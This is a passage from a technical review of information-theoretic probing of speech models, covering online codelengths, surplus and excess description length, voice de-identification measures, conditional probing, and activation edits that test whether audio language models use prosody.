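Usable information still assumes that the researcher can find the best predictor in the family. An online codelength doesn't, because it includes the bits needed to encode labels while the probe is still learning from a limited number of them. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) builds a similar limit into its definition of information and proves that this quantity need not obey the data-processing inequality. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* argues more broadly that the amount of information in data depends on the observer's computing power. For example, the output of a good pseudorandom generator is fully determined by a short seed, but an observer with limited computing time and no seed cannot distinguish it from true randomness.

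The reply justifies only the claim that this probe, trained in this way on up to 1,000 words, gives a shorter codelength for pitch from layer 3 than from layer 0, not the broader claim that layer 3 encodes pitch better.

### Layers that swap places as the dataset grows

That claim should include the number of words because adding words can change which layer has the shorter codelength. In the earlier two-layer example, the labels for 1,000 words took 510 bits with layer A and 598 with layer B, and both probes ended at 0.40 bits per label. If the researcher adds more words, the probe on layer A might stay at 0.40 bits per label while the probe on layer B, having trained on all 1,000 words, reaches 0.30.

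| Words | Layer A, bits | Layer B, bits | Compression, A | Compression, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 510 | 598 | 1.96 | 1.67 |
| 1,880 | 862 | 862 | 2.18 | 2.18 |
| 5,000 | 2,110 | 1,798 | 2.37 | 2.78 |
| 11,000 | 4,510 | 3,598 | 2.44 | 3.06 |

Layer B uses 0.10 fewer bits than layer A on each new word, so it makes up its 88-bit deficit after 880 more words. From 1,000 words on, the total codelengths in bits for *n* words are 110 + 0.40*n* for layer A and 298 + 0.30*n* for layer B. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* uses the same kind of sum, a fixed number of bits for the model plus some bits for each example, to predict which of several features a network will rely on. The network is predicted to use the simplest rule when there is little data, and to switch to a more accurate but more complicated rule once there are enough examples for the bits it saves to exceed the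 extra bits needed to describe it.

A probe on a single layer could go through the same change. Trained on a few hundred words, it might predict pitch from the speaker's sex, and learn to track pitch within each voice only with more data. A codelength from a small corpus would then mostly reflect how well the speaker's sex predicts pitch.

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, found such a reversal with part-of-speech labels on the text model ELMo. With 461 labels, layer 0 had the shortest code, at 1.28 kilobits compared with 1.46 for layer 1. With 474,838 labels, layer 0 had the longest, at 133 kilobits compared with 76. (Their figures are in nats, converted here to bits.)

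They explain the reversal with a curve that plots a probe's loss on new data against the number of training examples. An ordinary probe score is one point on the curve, and an online codelength is the area under the curve up to the dataset's size. Mutual information corresponds to the loss at the far end of the curve, with unlimited data and a probe that can represent any function. As a dataset grows, the codelength per label therefore depends less on how fast the probe learns and more on how well it eventually predicts.

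### Fixing the target loss

Whitney and colleagues propose choosing a target loss ε and measuring what it takes to reach it. Their surplus description length adds up only the bits above the target:

SDL = Σ max(0, *L*(*i*) − ε)

where *L*(*i*) is the expected loss on a new label after training on *i* examples. A simpler measure, ε sample complexity, is the smallest number of examples that brings the loss down to ε. Neither changes with the size of the dataset once the probe has reached the target. If it has not, the study can report only a lower limit.

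With a target of 0.45 bits per label, the surplus is 90 bits for layer A and 178 for layer B, however many more words are added. Both probes first meet this target after training on 400 words, so the two layers have the same sample complexity. With a target of 0.35 bits, the surplus for layer B is 248 bits. The probe on layer A never reaches that target, so its surplus grows by 0.05 bits with every word and exceeds 660 bits by 11,000 words.

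With 461 ELMo labels, no layer reached the target of 0.1 nats (0.14 bits). With 474,838 labels, layer 1 reached it with a surplus of 4.0 kilobits and layer 2 with a surplus of 10.2 kilobits, but layer 0 still did not. A ranking based on the smaller dataset would have put layer 0 first.

The method replaces one choice with another, because the result depends on the target. A target of 0.45 favours layer A, while a target of 0.35 favours layer B. Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw data and using its validation loss as the target. For pitch, this model could be a large network trained on spectrograms. The target must also allow for label errors. If 5 per cent of the labels are wrong, as assumed earlier, a target below 0.29 bits would give every layer an infinite surplus.

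### Excess description length and regret

Two measures from 2026 avoid choosing a target by using the loss of the finished probe. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* subtracts the number of bits that the finished probe would need for *n* new labels:

EDL = *L*(online) − *n* × (test loss of the final probe)

This is the model cost from earlier, calculated with held-out data. In the example, it is 110 bits for layer A and 298 bits for layer B. It stays the same as the dataset grows because the finished probes no longer improve. With unlimited data, it converges to the surplus description length for the best achievable loss.

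Excess description length is low when the probe can read a feature almost immediately, but also when the labels are random and the probe has nothing to learn that would help on new data. Layer B has the higher value partly because its probe learned slowly and partly because that probe ended up predicting better. A study therefore has to report the final loss as well.

Yang and colleagues instead subtract the finished probe's codelength for the training labels, and call the result the prequential regret. The regret needs no held-out data, but it includes whatever the probe has memorised. Suppose an MLP memorises 1,000 coin-toss labels perfectly. The online code takes about 1,000 bits and the finished probe needs almost none for the same labels, so the regret is about 1,000 bits. The excess description length is about zero, or negative if the finished probe is overconfident on new words. Comparing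 the two measures would show how much of a probe's learning was memorisation. In Yang and colleagues' image networks, the regret correlated at above 0.9 with the gap between performance on training data and on new data.

### The de-identification ratio

The choice between measuring information and measuring ease matters most when a long code is the desired result, as in Weston and colleagues' test of how well VQP conceals the speaker. Each trial paired two speech samples, and a probe had to predict from their representations, *r* and *s*, whether they came from the same speaker. The de-identification ratio is

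*D* = *t*₁/*n* − (1/*n*) Σ log₂ *pᵢ*(*y* | *r*, *s*)

where *n* is the number of trials, *t*₁ is the number in the first block, at 1 bit each, and the sum runs over all later trials. This is the online codelength divided by the uniform one, or the inverse of compression. A ratio near 0 means that the probe quickly learned to recognise speakers, and a ratio of 1 means that it saved nothing.

Weston and colleagues also simulated an attacker who has one sample from each of ten people and must find the one who matches a new recording.

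| Representation | De-identification ratio | Simulated identification among ten people |
|---|---|---|
| VQP | 1.10 | 1.58% |
| TRILL | 0.90 | 5.10% |
| vq-wav2vec | 0.84 | 24.8% |
| Mockingjay | 0.60 | 44.3% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 0.56 | 37.7% |
| x-vectors | 0.36 | 66.1% |

The x-vectors come from a network trained to recognise speakers, so their low ratio is expected. Their code took 16.16 kilobits, and the probe's AUC was 0.99. Weston and colleagues call VQP the most de-identified model in the comparison. Its code took 51.06 kilobits, longer than the uniform code, but the probe's AUC was still 0.73, well above chance.

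### How a probe can recognise speakers and still need a long code

Unlike AUC, the codelength depends on the probe's confidence, and overconfidence can make it longer than that of the uniform code. Suppose a probe is right in two trials out of three. For the same set of answers, a label takes 0.92 bits on average if the probe always assigns its answer a probability of 67 per cent, 1.09 bits at 86 per cent, and 1.49 bits at 95 per cent.

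A rough estimate of this effect assumes that the probe's scores form two bell curves of equal width and that half the trials have matching speakers. An AUC of 0.73 would then allow a ratio as low as about 0.88, and VQP's actual ratio is 0.22 higher. For the x-vectors, an AUC of 0.99 would allow a ratio of about 0.18, and the actual ratio is 0.18 above that. By this estimate, learning and miscalibration add a similar excess to both codes, but only VQP's ratio exceeds 1, because its AUC allowed so little compression.

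The ratio therefore depends on the number of trials. VQP's codelength and ratio imply about 46,000 trials. If all of its excess codelength came from learning, the ratio would fall below 1 at about 84,000 trials, and the result would no longer count as "de-identified". An attacker could collect far more trials than that, since 1,000 recordings form 499,500 pairs, although many pairs share a recording.

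A ratio above 1 also offers no more privacy than a ratio of exactly 1, because anyone can ignore the probe and use the uniform code. For example, removing the quantizer from VQP raised the ratio to 1.15, and quantizing only the training targets raised it to 1.18, although Weston and colleagues had expected quantization to hide speakers better. They suggest that these variants may predict less well in general.

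A codelength gives a lower limit on the information in a representation, but a guarantee of privacy needs an upper limit. A short code proves that the representation contains information about the speaker, while a long code may only mean that the probe was too small, was trained on too few examples or received the wrong summary of the data. Weston and colleagues averaged the vectors over time and warn that this could make speakers seem harder to identify than they are. They also justify their measure by noting that real attackers may have sophisticated models and unlimited computing power, but ease of extraction matters least to such attackers.

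VQP has one firm upper limit: its quantizers pass at most 15 bits per word. This is not very restrictive, since three words can carry 45 bits, and 33 are enough to identify one person among eight billion.

The simulated identification rate of 1.58 per cent is also misleading, because random guessing among ten people would succeed 10 per cent of the time. The simulation multiplies the probabilities of ten separate yes-or-no decisions, so it counts only the cases where all ten are right. A real attacker could choose the person with the highest score. Under the same bell-curve assumption, and with independent scores, that attacker would find the right person about 30 per cent of the time at an AUC of 0.73.

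### Recognising speakers without timbre

VQP removes most of the timbre from speech, but later studies show that the rest of the voice can also identify a speaker. For *The influence of non-timbral cues in voice anonymisation and evaluation* (2025), Bakari, Le Blouch and colleagues trained speaker recognisers on more than a million recordings converted into other people's voices. The conversion masked the original timbre but kept the timing and much of the speaking style. Because the training labels still named the original speakers, the recognisers had to learn from the cues that remained.

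Bakari and colleagues measured performance by equal error rate, which is the error rate when a recogniser is set to wrongly accept and wrongly reject speakers equally often. Guessing gives 50 per cent. On ordinary speech, a recogniser built on WavLM and trained on converted voices had an error rate of 7.8 per cent, compared with 0.4 per cent for one trained on unconverted voices. On speech from one anonymisation system, however, training on converted voices lowered the error rate from 44.5 to 32.0 per cent. They acknowledge that some of the original timbre may have survived the conversion, and that there is no clear boundary between timbre and other cues.

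Everson and Ostendorf measured the same kind of leak in their prosody encoder, which receives an estimate of the sound at the vocal folds with frequencies above 1,000 hertz removed. A classifier identified speakers from the encoder's output with 41 per cent accuracy, compared with 64 per cent for HuBERT's last layer. Training the encoder on targets with each speaker's average pitch removed made little difference, with accuracy at 42 per cent, but adding a penalty for revealing the speaker reduced it to 14 per cent. Weston and colleagues had also found that their pitch shift had little effect, since VQP's ratio was 1.05 without it. Average pitch is evidently only a small part of what makes a speaker recognisable from prosody.

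### Newer privacy measures

Chandra, Pettenò and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure*, count the bits that a representation reveals about a speaker's identity. For each recording, they rank *N* reference speakers by similarity and note the position of the correct one. If the correct speaker comes in position *j* with probability γⱼ, that position reveals

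log₂(*N*γⱼ)

bits. (The paper prints the formula with the opposite sign, but its results match this version.) With 40 speakers, a uniform spread over all positions reveals nothing. In unprotected speech, the correct speaker came first 57 per cent of the time, which reveals 4.5 bits.

The measure detected a serious failure that the equal error rate missed. Two anonymisation systems, T8-5 and T10-2, had almost identical equal error rates of 40.9 and 40.8 per cent, but the correct speaker ranked first for 5 per cent of recordings with T8-5 and 69 per cent with T10-2. Chandra and colleagues suspect that T10-2 had left the reference recordings effectively unprotected. The standard test compared those recordings with anonymised ones, and the mismatch made the system look private.

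The newer measures give the largest disclosure as well as the average, as does an earlier framework called ZEBRA. The de-identification ratio gives only an average over all trials, so a few speakers with very distinctive prosody could be easy to recognise even if the ratio barely changed. The newer measures still depend on the strength of the attack. For the anonymisation system B5, the average disclosure was 0.02 bits with a recogniser trained on ordinary speech and 0.14 bits when Chandra and colleagues used one trained on speech from B5.

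## Whether the model holds and uses the feature itself

A layer can give a short code for the first formant only because it holds the vowel or the speaker's sex, which correlate with that formant. Weston and colleagues suspected that pitch may have contributed to their formant scores. Even if the layer does hold the formant itself, the model may never use it. Further experiments are needed to rule out correlated features and to test whether the model uses the feature.

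### Balancing the data

The simplest remedy for a correlated feature is to choose words so that the feature no longer predicts the label. For F1, a researcher can keep equal numbers of words with high and low F1 for each vowel and sex, but this may discard most of the data. Suppose half of 1,000 words have an open vowel, and nine in ten of these have an F1 above the mean, while nine in ten of the others fall below it. Balancing by vowel alone then leaves 200 words. Setting a separate threshold for each combination of vowel and sex keeps all 1,000, but the probe must then predict whether F1 is high for that vowel and sex, rather than whether it is high overall.

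Some corpora avoid the problem by having people say the same words in different ways. This works only if the words match exactly. For questions and statements, Peng and Nuchged used three sentence pairs from IViE, a corpus of British dialects, read by 72 speakers. Two pairs have identical wording, but the third pairs the statement "We live in Ealing" with the question "You live in Ealing?"

A probe that recognised only this pronoun, and guessed on the other two pairs, would be right 67 per cent of the time and save 0.33 bits per label. The actual probes on the audio were right 71 to 81 per cent of the time, and those on the late layers of three of the four models saved 0.23 to 0.41 bits. Much of what looks like intonation in those three models could therefore be the pronoun. Repeating the analysis on only the two identical pairs would show whether it is. In the fourth model the probe saved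 a full bit, which the pronoun cannot explain.

### Counting only the extra bits

A researcher can also leave the data as it is and give the probe the correlated feature for free. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, train one probe on a baseline *B* joined to the representation *x*, and another on the baseline joined to a row of zeros. The difference between their scores is what the representation adds. They designed the method for held-out loss but note that it also works with MDL probes, where the quantity of interest is

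extra bits saved = *L*(*y* | *B*) − *L*(*y* | *B*, *x*)

The following invented example uses 1,000 F1 labels and two layers, C and D. The baseline is the vowel and the speaker's sex.

| Input to the probe | Layer C, bits | Layer D, bits |
|---|---|---|
| Vowel and sex only | 650 | 650 |
| Layer only | 600 | 800 |
| Layer, vowel and sex | 590 | 560 |
| Extra bits saved by the layer | 60 | 90 |

Layer D saves more bits than layer C when the probe is also given the vowel and the speaker's sex. Without that conditioning, layer C looks far better, and layer D looks worse than a probe given only the vowel and sex. Layer D may have lost most of the vowel information while keeping the finer differences in F1 between one "ah" and another.

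Hewitt and colleagues found a milder version of this in text models, using linear probes for parts of speech. In ELMo, subtracting the baseline score put layer 1 ahead of layer 2 by 0.20 bits to 0.16. Conditioning on the input layer, which identifies the word, narrowed the gap to 0.22 against 0.20. About half of layer 1's lead had therefore come from information available from the word itself, as Hewitt and Liang had suspected. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer model, part-of-speech information had seemed to fade in the later layers, but conditioning showed that only the part explained by the word faded. The rest survived much deeper into the network. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning did not change the pattern.

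The probe with two inputs has more weights to learn, which can lengthen its code even if the layer adds nothing. The combined code may be 680 bits instead of 650, for example. A fairer comparison replaces the row of zeros with the layer's vector for a different word that has the same vowel and a speaker of the same sex. This keeps the input the same size and removes only information finer than vowel and speaker sex.

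The method also depends on how well the researcher measures the correlate. If the baseline uses pitch from a tracker that makes octave errors, and the layer encodes pitch more accurately, the layer will save extra bits on the F1 labels just because its pitch information is better. Vowel labels taken from a dictionary cause the same problem when the speaker pronounced a different vowel.

For continuous labels, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) divides the gain in R² by the headroom, the gap between what the baseline determines about the target and what the full input determines. Suppose the speaker's sex alone explains 0.64 of the variance in F0 and the full recording explains 0.94, which leaves a headroom of 0.30. If sex and a layer together explain 0.85, the layer adds 0.21 of that 0.30, or 70 per cent. If the layer alone explains 0.79, the same calculation gives 50 per cent. With ideal predictors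 and unlimited data, the score from the layer alone can understate what the layer adds to the baseline but cannot overstate it.

Pitch labels measured relative to each speaker's median, such as those of Tanibata and colleagues, already control for differences in median pitch between speakers. They don't control for vowels or loudness, which also vary with pitch from word to word.

### Changing one feature in the recording

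Resynthesis software can change the pitch or length of a syllable without changing the words or the speaker. In *Is Prosody Encoded in the Neural Audio Codec Mimi?*, Ballier, Saloev and colleagues (2026) did this to the last syllable of one sentence, "He arrived on time". They made 1,029 variants, with pitch from 100 to 490 hertz and duration from 10 to 390 milliseconds, both in steps of 10. They also varied the glissando, or pitch glide.

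Mimi turned each variant into codes, one from each of its eight codebooks every 80 milliseconds. A nearest-neighbour classifier then predicted each variant's setting from 64 codes covering the altered syllable. It compared each variant with all the others and found the closest matches by counting shared codes, giving more weight to the more informative positions.

| Setting | Accuracy |
|---|---|
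| Duration | 92.3% |
| Pitch | 15.5% |
| Glissando | 8.1% |

Ballier and colleagues conclude that the "acoustic" codebooks, 1 to 7, correlate strongly with duration but not with pitch or glissando. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the combination of codes and the combination of settings that correlate most strongly with each other. The correlation was about 0.50, so the two combinations share about a quarter of their variance.

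Both accuracy figures are hard to interpret. Ballier and colleagues warn that duration may be easy to predict because a longer syllable produces more codes. In that case, the 92.3 per cent accuracy would result from Mimi's fixed time step, and no code would need to represent duration.

The pitch figure probably understates how much pitch information the codes carry. With 40 possible pitches, a random guess would be right about 2.5 per cent of the time. The classifier gets no credit for a near miss, even though neighbouring settings around 400 hertz differ by less than half a semitone. It also treats codes as arbitrary names, so two codes that represent nearly the same sound count as a complete mismatch. Vigneaux and Cole's probes, which used Mimi's vectors, distinguished rising from falling tunes well above chance.

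The experiment does rule out the usual correlates, since every variant has the same speaker and words. Natural recordings do not. In a corpus of American English, Ballier and colleagues found that 265 of the 858 codes in use in codebook 1 (31 per cent) occurred with only one sex, compared with 9 per cent in codebook 0. Some of these codes may be exclusive to one sex only because they are rare. Still, information about the speaker's sex could greatly improve a pitch probe's results on codebook 1.

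Resynthesis can introduce a new correlate of pitch, because software that moves one voice from 100 to 490 hertz usually distorts it, and larger shifts distort it more. A probe trained on the altered recordings could learn to detect the distortion. It is safer to train the probe on natural speech and use altered recordings only to test it. If the probe reads pitch, its output should change when the researcher raises the pitch and stay the same when the researcher shifts the formants. With an MDL probe, the researcher would test the final probe, the one trained on all the natural words.

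### Predicting the layer from the features

*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) reverses the direction of probing with its Encoding Probe, which predicts the layer's vectors from known features. The score is the unexplained variance, the share of the variation in the vectors that the features don't predict. The researcher then removes one set of features, fits the probe again and records how much the unexplained variance rises. If pitch adds nothing to what the speaker's identity and the speech sounds already supply, removing it makes no difference.

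They took about 230,000 frames from 100 hours of read English and used ridge regression, a linear method with a penalty on large weights. The feature sets included 25 acoustic measurements (including pitch, loudness and the formants), the probability of each speech sound, and the speaker's identity. They tested three versions of the smaller wav2vec 2.0: the original, one fine-tuned to transcribe speech and one fine-tuned to recognise speakers.

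With ordinary probes on the original model, speaker identity reached a balanced accuracy of 94.5 per cent at its best layer, and speech sounds reached 70.3 per cent. In the Encoding Probe, however, removing the acoustic measurements or the speech sounds raised the unexplained variance more than removing the speaker did, at every layer. The original model's vectors therefore vary more with what someone is saying than with who is speaking, although the speaker is easier to decode.

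The contrast was sharpest in the model fine-tuned to recognise speakers. In layers 9 to 12, the features together explained most of the variation, but without speaker identity, the remaining features explained almost none of it. Leaving out the speech sounds barely changed how much was explained, yet an ordinary probe could decode them from the same layers. As in the comparison with ABX tests, a probe can decode a feature that accounts for very little of the variation.

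Comparisons between feature sets need care because larger sets explain more. When Shen and colleagues cut word embeddings from 100 numbers per word to 25, to match the number of acoustic measurements, the embeddings kept only about 57 per cent of their contribution. They consider it more reliable to compare one feature set across several models. Shuffling a set instead of removing it gave nearly the same results, so the effects of removal were not caused by having fewer inputs.

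The published analysis removes all 25 acoustic measurements together, so it does not show how much pitch contributes on its own. Removing only F0 would show this, though the result would mostly reflect pitch movement, since the speaker's identity already accounts for average pitch. Correlated measurements also share information. If pitch and loudness rise together, removing either one may have little effect while removing both has a large one, so the researcher has to test removing them separately and together.

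### A short code for a shortcut the model avoids

No probe in either direction shows that the model uses a feature. The clearest evidence based on codelengths comes from *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021). They fine-tuned the text model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Such models often learn the shortcut of answering yes whenever every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. Mendelson and Belinkov found that training methods meant to discourage this shortcut made it easier to read from the model.

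Debiasing usually made the shortcut easier to extract from the model. With ordinary training, an online code for one shortcut, word overlap, had a compression of 3.2, and the model correctly answered 38.9 per cent of the examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. One debiasing method raised compression to 4.9 and accuracy on those examples to 74.0 per cent. In six of seven combinations of shortcut and dataset, compression of the shortcut also tended to be higher for models that resisted it better. On another dataset, two methods improved the answers even though they slightly reduced compression.

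The compression figures are probably too high. BERT with random weights scored 1.4, although the probe was right only 59.7 per cent of the time on two equally common labels. At that accuracy, compression cannot exceed about 1.24. Dividing a uniform code in bits by an online code in nats would explain the discrepancy, because it would multiply every figure by 1.44. The corrected values would be about 2.2 and 3.4, and the models would rank in the same order.

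How easily a feature can be extracted helps predict whether a model will learn to use it. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) builds on work by Lovering and colleagues, who found that a feature's extractability after pre-training and the amount of evidence for it in the fine-tuning data predict how much it influences the fine-tuned model's decisions.

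*What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports a similar preference. When several features predicted the right answer, models tended to rely on the one that was easiest to decode before training, sometimes over a more reliable one. Training suppressed the features that the models did not use, but many remained partly decodable. A short code for pitch in a pre-trained speech model therefore suggests that the model could use pitch when trained on a later task. After that training, we can't tell from the code length whether the model does use pitch.

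### Hearing a question and answering "statement"

Peng and Nuchged followed prosody through four language models that accept audio: Qwen2.5-Omni, Phi-4-multimodal, Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio. In each, an audio encoder processes the recording and passes its output to a language model with 28 or 32 layers. Besides the 430 IViE clips, they used 4,348 clips from CREMA-D and 10,073 from VESUS, two corpora in which actors speak each sentence in happy, sad, angry and neutral voices. They excluded DeSTA2.5 from the tests on CREMA-D because its training data included that corpus.

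They made three measurements on each combination of model and corpus:

1. A linear probe on every layer of the audio encoder, and on its final output to the language model, tested whether the prosody was still readable. The same probe on an encoder with random weights served as a baseline.
2. A "logit lens" applied the language model's own output weights to its internal state at each layer, at the position where the answer begins. It then compared the scores for words such as "question" and "statement".
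3. The model answered questions about the prosody from a bare transcript, from the audio, and from a transcript with a written cue such as "(asking a question)".

Peng and Nuchged scored the answers by recall, the share of clips in a class that the model identifies. Recall from the transcript is the floor, and recall with the written cue is the reference. If a model identifies 20 per cent of the questions from the transcript, 80 per cent with the cue and 50 per cent from the audio, its recall from the audio is halfway between the floor and the reference.

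Each cell below gives the probe's accuracy on the encoder's final output, followed by the share of the range that the answers recovered. Guessing is 50 per cent accurate for questions and 25 per cent for emotions.

| Model | Question or statement | Emotion, CREMA-D | Emotion, VESUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 81% / 36% | 88% / 48% | 71% / 24% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 79% / 31% | 54% / 23% | 42% / 16% |
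| Audio Flamingo 3 | 71% / 30% | 92% / 92% | 69% / 43% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 76% / 0% | excluded | 72% / 59% |

Phi-4 loses information about emotion before its language model receives it. On CREMA-D, its encoder scored 84 per cent in the middle layers but only 54 per cent at the output, slightly below the random baseline. In the other three models, the encoder output scored 19 to 35 percentage points above the baseline in every test.

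DeSTA2.5 shows the widest gap between the information it holds and the answers it gives. A linear probe on its late layers separated questions from statements perfectly, yet the model answered "statement" for every clip unless the transcript contained the written cue. On VESUS, by contrast, the logit lens found only a weak emotion signal in Qwen2.5-Omni's late layers (AUC 0.63), although emotion was readable from the audio output. Peng and Nuchged therefore class this problem partly as a failure of interpretation.

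The lens can miss information that a trained probe finds. For Phi-4 on CREMA-D, it reached an AUC of only 0.61, while a linear probe at the same layer extracted 0.93 of a possible 2 bits. The lens checks only whether the state already points towards the answer words, so it is better than a probe at measuring what the model is about to do but worse at measuring what the state contains.

The written cue is also an imperfect reference. Peng and Nuchged acknowledge that a model would produce the same pattern if it gave words more weight than tone of voice. Such a model would still fail to make full use of the prosody, but the recovered share does not show at which step it fails.

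### Editing the model's internal state

To find out whether the late signal can affect the answers, Peng and Nuchged changed it. They chose the layer where the lens worked best and computed the average state for each class, for example *μ*₊ for angry clips and *μ*₋ for neutral ones. Then they ran the model on a new clip, and at that layer they replaced the state *h* at the answer position with

*h* + α(*μ*₊ − *μ*₋)

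The factor α sets the strength of the edit. The rest of the computation ran as usual. The experiment covered three contrasts (question against statement, happy against sad, and neutral against angry), with 18 combinations of model, corpus and contrast in total.

In all 18 combinations, a larger α moved the answer towards the intended class, and the log-odds of the two answers rose by 0.29 to 3.20 per unit of α. With Qwen2.5-Omni on CREMA-D, the share of angry clips that the model labelled angry rose from 37 per cent without the edit to 76 per cent at α = 1 and 100 per cent at α = 2. Recall reached 100 per cent in 15 of the 18 combinations. DeSTA2.5 still labelled every question a statement at α = 8.

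Activation patching is a similar test that uses natural states. Peng and Nuchged took the state from a matching clip of the opposite class and inserted it at the same layer and position. All 36 shifts went in the predicted direction, and swaps in opposite directions had nearly equal effects. On VESUS, the shifts were between 3.3 and 5.2 in Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5, and at most 0.6 in Phi-4. Patching at layer 1 in Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4 had almost no effect.

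They also broke the state down with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each state using a few active features from a large dictionary. Between 33 and 102 features, at most half a per cent of the dictionary, accounted for 95 per cent of the estimated effect on the answer. Strengthening only these features raised recall to at least 99 per cent in 17 of the 18 combinations. DeSTA2.5, on which the simpler edit had failed, now recognised every question.

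### How an edit can mislead

These results establish that the late state can control the answer, but not that the edits made the models better at detecting prosody. A model that labels every clip angry has 100 per cent recall for anger, and Peng and Nuchged report that strong edits also caused some clips of the other class to be misclassified. They describe the effect as a bias towards one answer. A stricter test would report accuracy on both classes after the edit.

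The edit can also be too large. At α = 1, it moves a state by the full distance between the class averages. Angry clips already start near the angry average, so the edit pushes them beyond where angry speech normally lies. For Qwen2.5-Omni on CREMA-D, the distance between the averages is about 19 per cent of the length of a typical state, so at α = 5 the edit is nearly as long as the state itself. The result may be a state that no natural recording would produce. Patching avoids this problem because the inserted state comes from a real clip.

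The edits were also made late in the model, for example at layer 26 of 28 in Qwen2.5-Omni. That layer was chosen because the contrast could be decoded there with the model's output weights, so an edit along such a direction will tend to raise the score of the word "angry" almost automatically. The near-zero effect at layer 1 doesn't rule this out, because the answer position may not yet contain much information from the audio. A random edit of the same size at layer 26 would be a more informative control.

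Correlated features are a problem for edits as well as probes, because a direction that separates two classes contains everything that differs between them. When Peng and Nuchged compared the most influential sparse features with measurements of the audio, some emotion features followed loudness closely, with absolute correlations of up to 0.73. The intonation features had correlations of only about 0.3 with the slope of F0, and in Audio Flamingo 3 they followed duration more than pitch. In the Ealing sentences, the direction could also include the pronoun. The edits therefore show that the models' answers respond to whatever separates questions from statements in this corpus, which may be only partly pitch.

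Removing a direction answers a different question from adding one. Adding it shows that the signal is enough to change the output, while removing it tests whether the model needs the signal. If *u* is a direction of length 1, the edit is

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *u*)*u*

which sets the state's component along *u* to zero and leaves the rest alone. If the model then does worse at recognising questions, and removing random directions of similar size does no such harm, it probably relied on something along *u*.

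An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. To check for this, the researcher trains a new probe on the altered states and measures its codelength. If the code is still much shorter than the class-prior code, the edit did not remove the feature, and the unchanged answer is little evidence of whether the model uses it.

Damage from an edit can be equally hard to interpret. When Ballier and colleagues replaced Mimi's codebook 0 with arbitrary numbers, they found that the decoded speech still sounded very similar. When they altered several codebooks at once, the result was noisy, with unintelligible words. They suspect the decoder needs the codes to fit together. A drop in performance after such an edit may mean only that the rest of the model can't process the altered state.

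Most speech models in the earlier sections don't answer questions, so testing whether they use a feature requires some other output. For wav2vec 2.0, a researcher could remove a pitch direction from layer 3 and check whether the model gets worse at identifying masked frames. A version fine-tuned to transcribe Mandarin would allow a more specific test. If it uses pitch to tell tones apart, removing the direction should make it confuse words that differ only in tone, without affecting most other words.

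### Matching the claim to the evidence

The table gives the strongest conclusion about pitch at layer 3 that each kind of evidence could support.

| Evidence | Claim |
|---|---|
| The code is clearly shorter than for an untrained network and a spectrogram | Training made pitch easier for this kind of probe to read from layer 3 |
| The layer still saves bits when the probe already knows the speaker and the vowel | Layer 3 holds information about pitch beyond what those two correlates supply |
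| A probe trained on natural speech follows resynthesised changes in pitch and ignores changes in the formants | The probe reads pitch itself, for voices and changes like those tested |
| Unexplained variance rises when F0 leaves the Encoding Probe | Pitch accounts for some of the variation in layer 3 that the other listed features do not |
| Adding a pitch direction changes the output more than a random edit of the same size | Information along that direction can affect the output |
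| Removing the direction harms a task that depends on pitch, and mostly spares the others | The model uses pitch information from layer 3 in that task |
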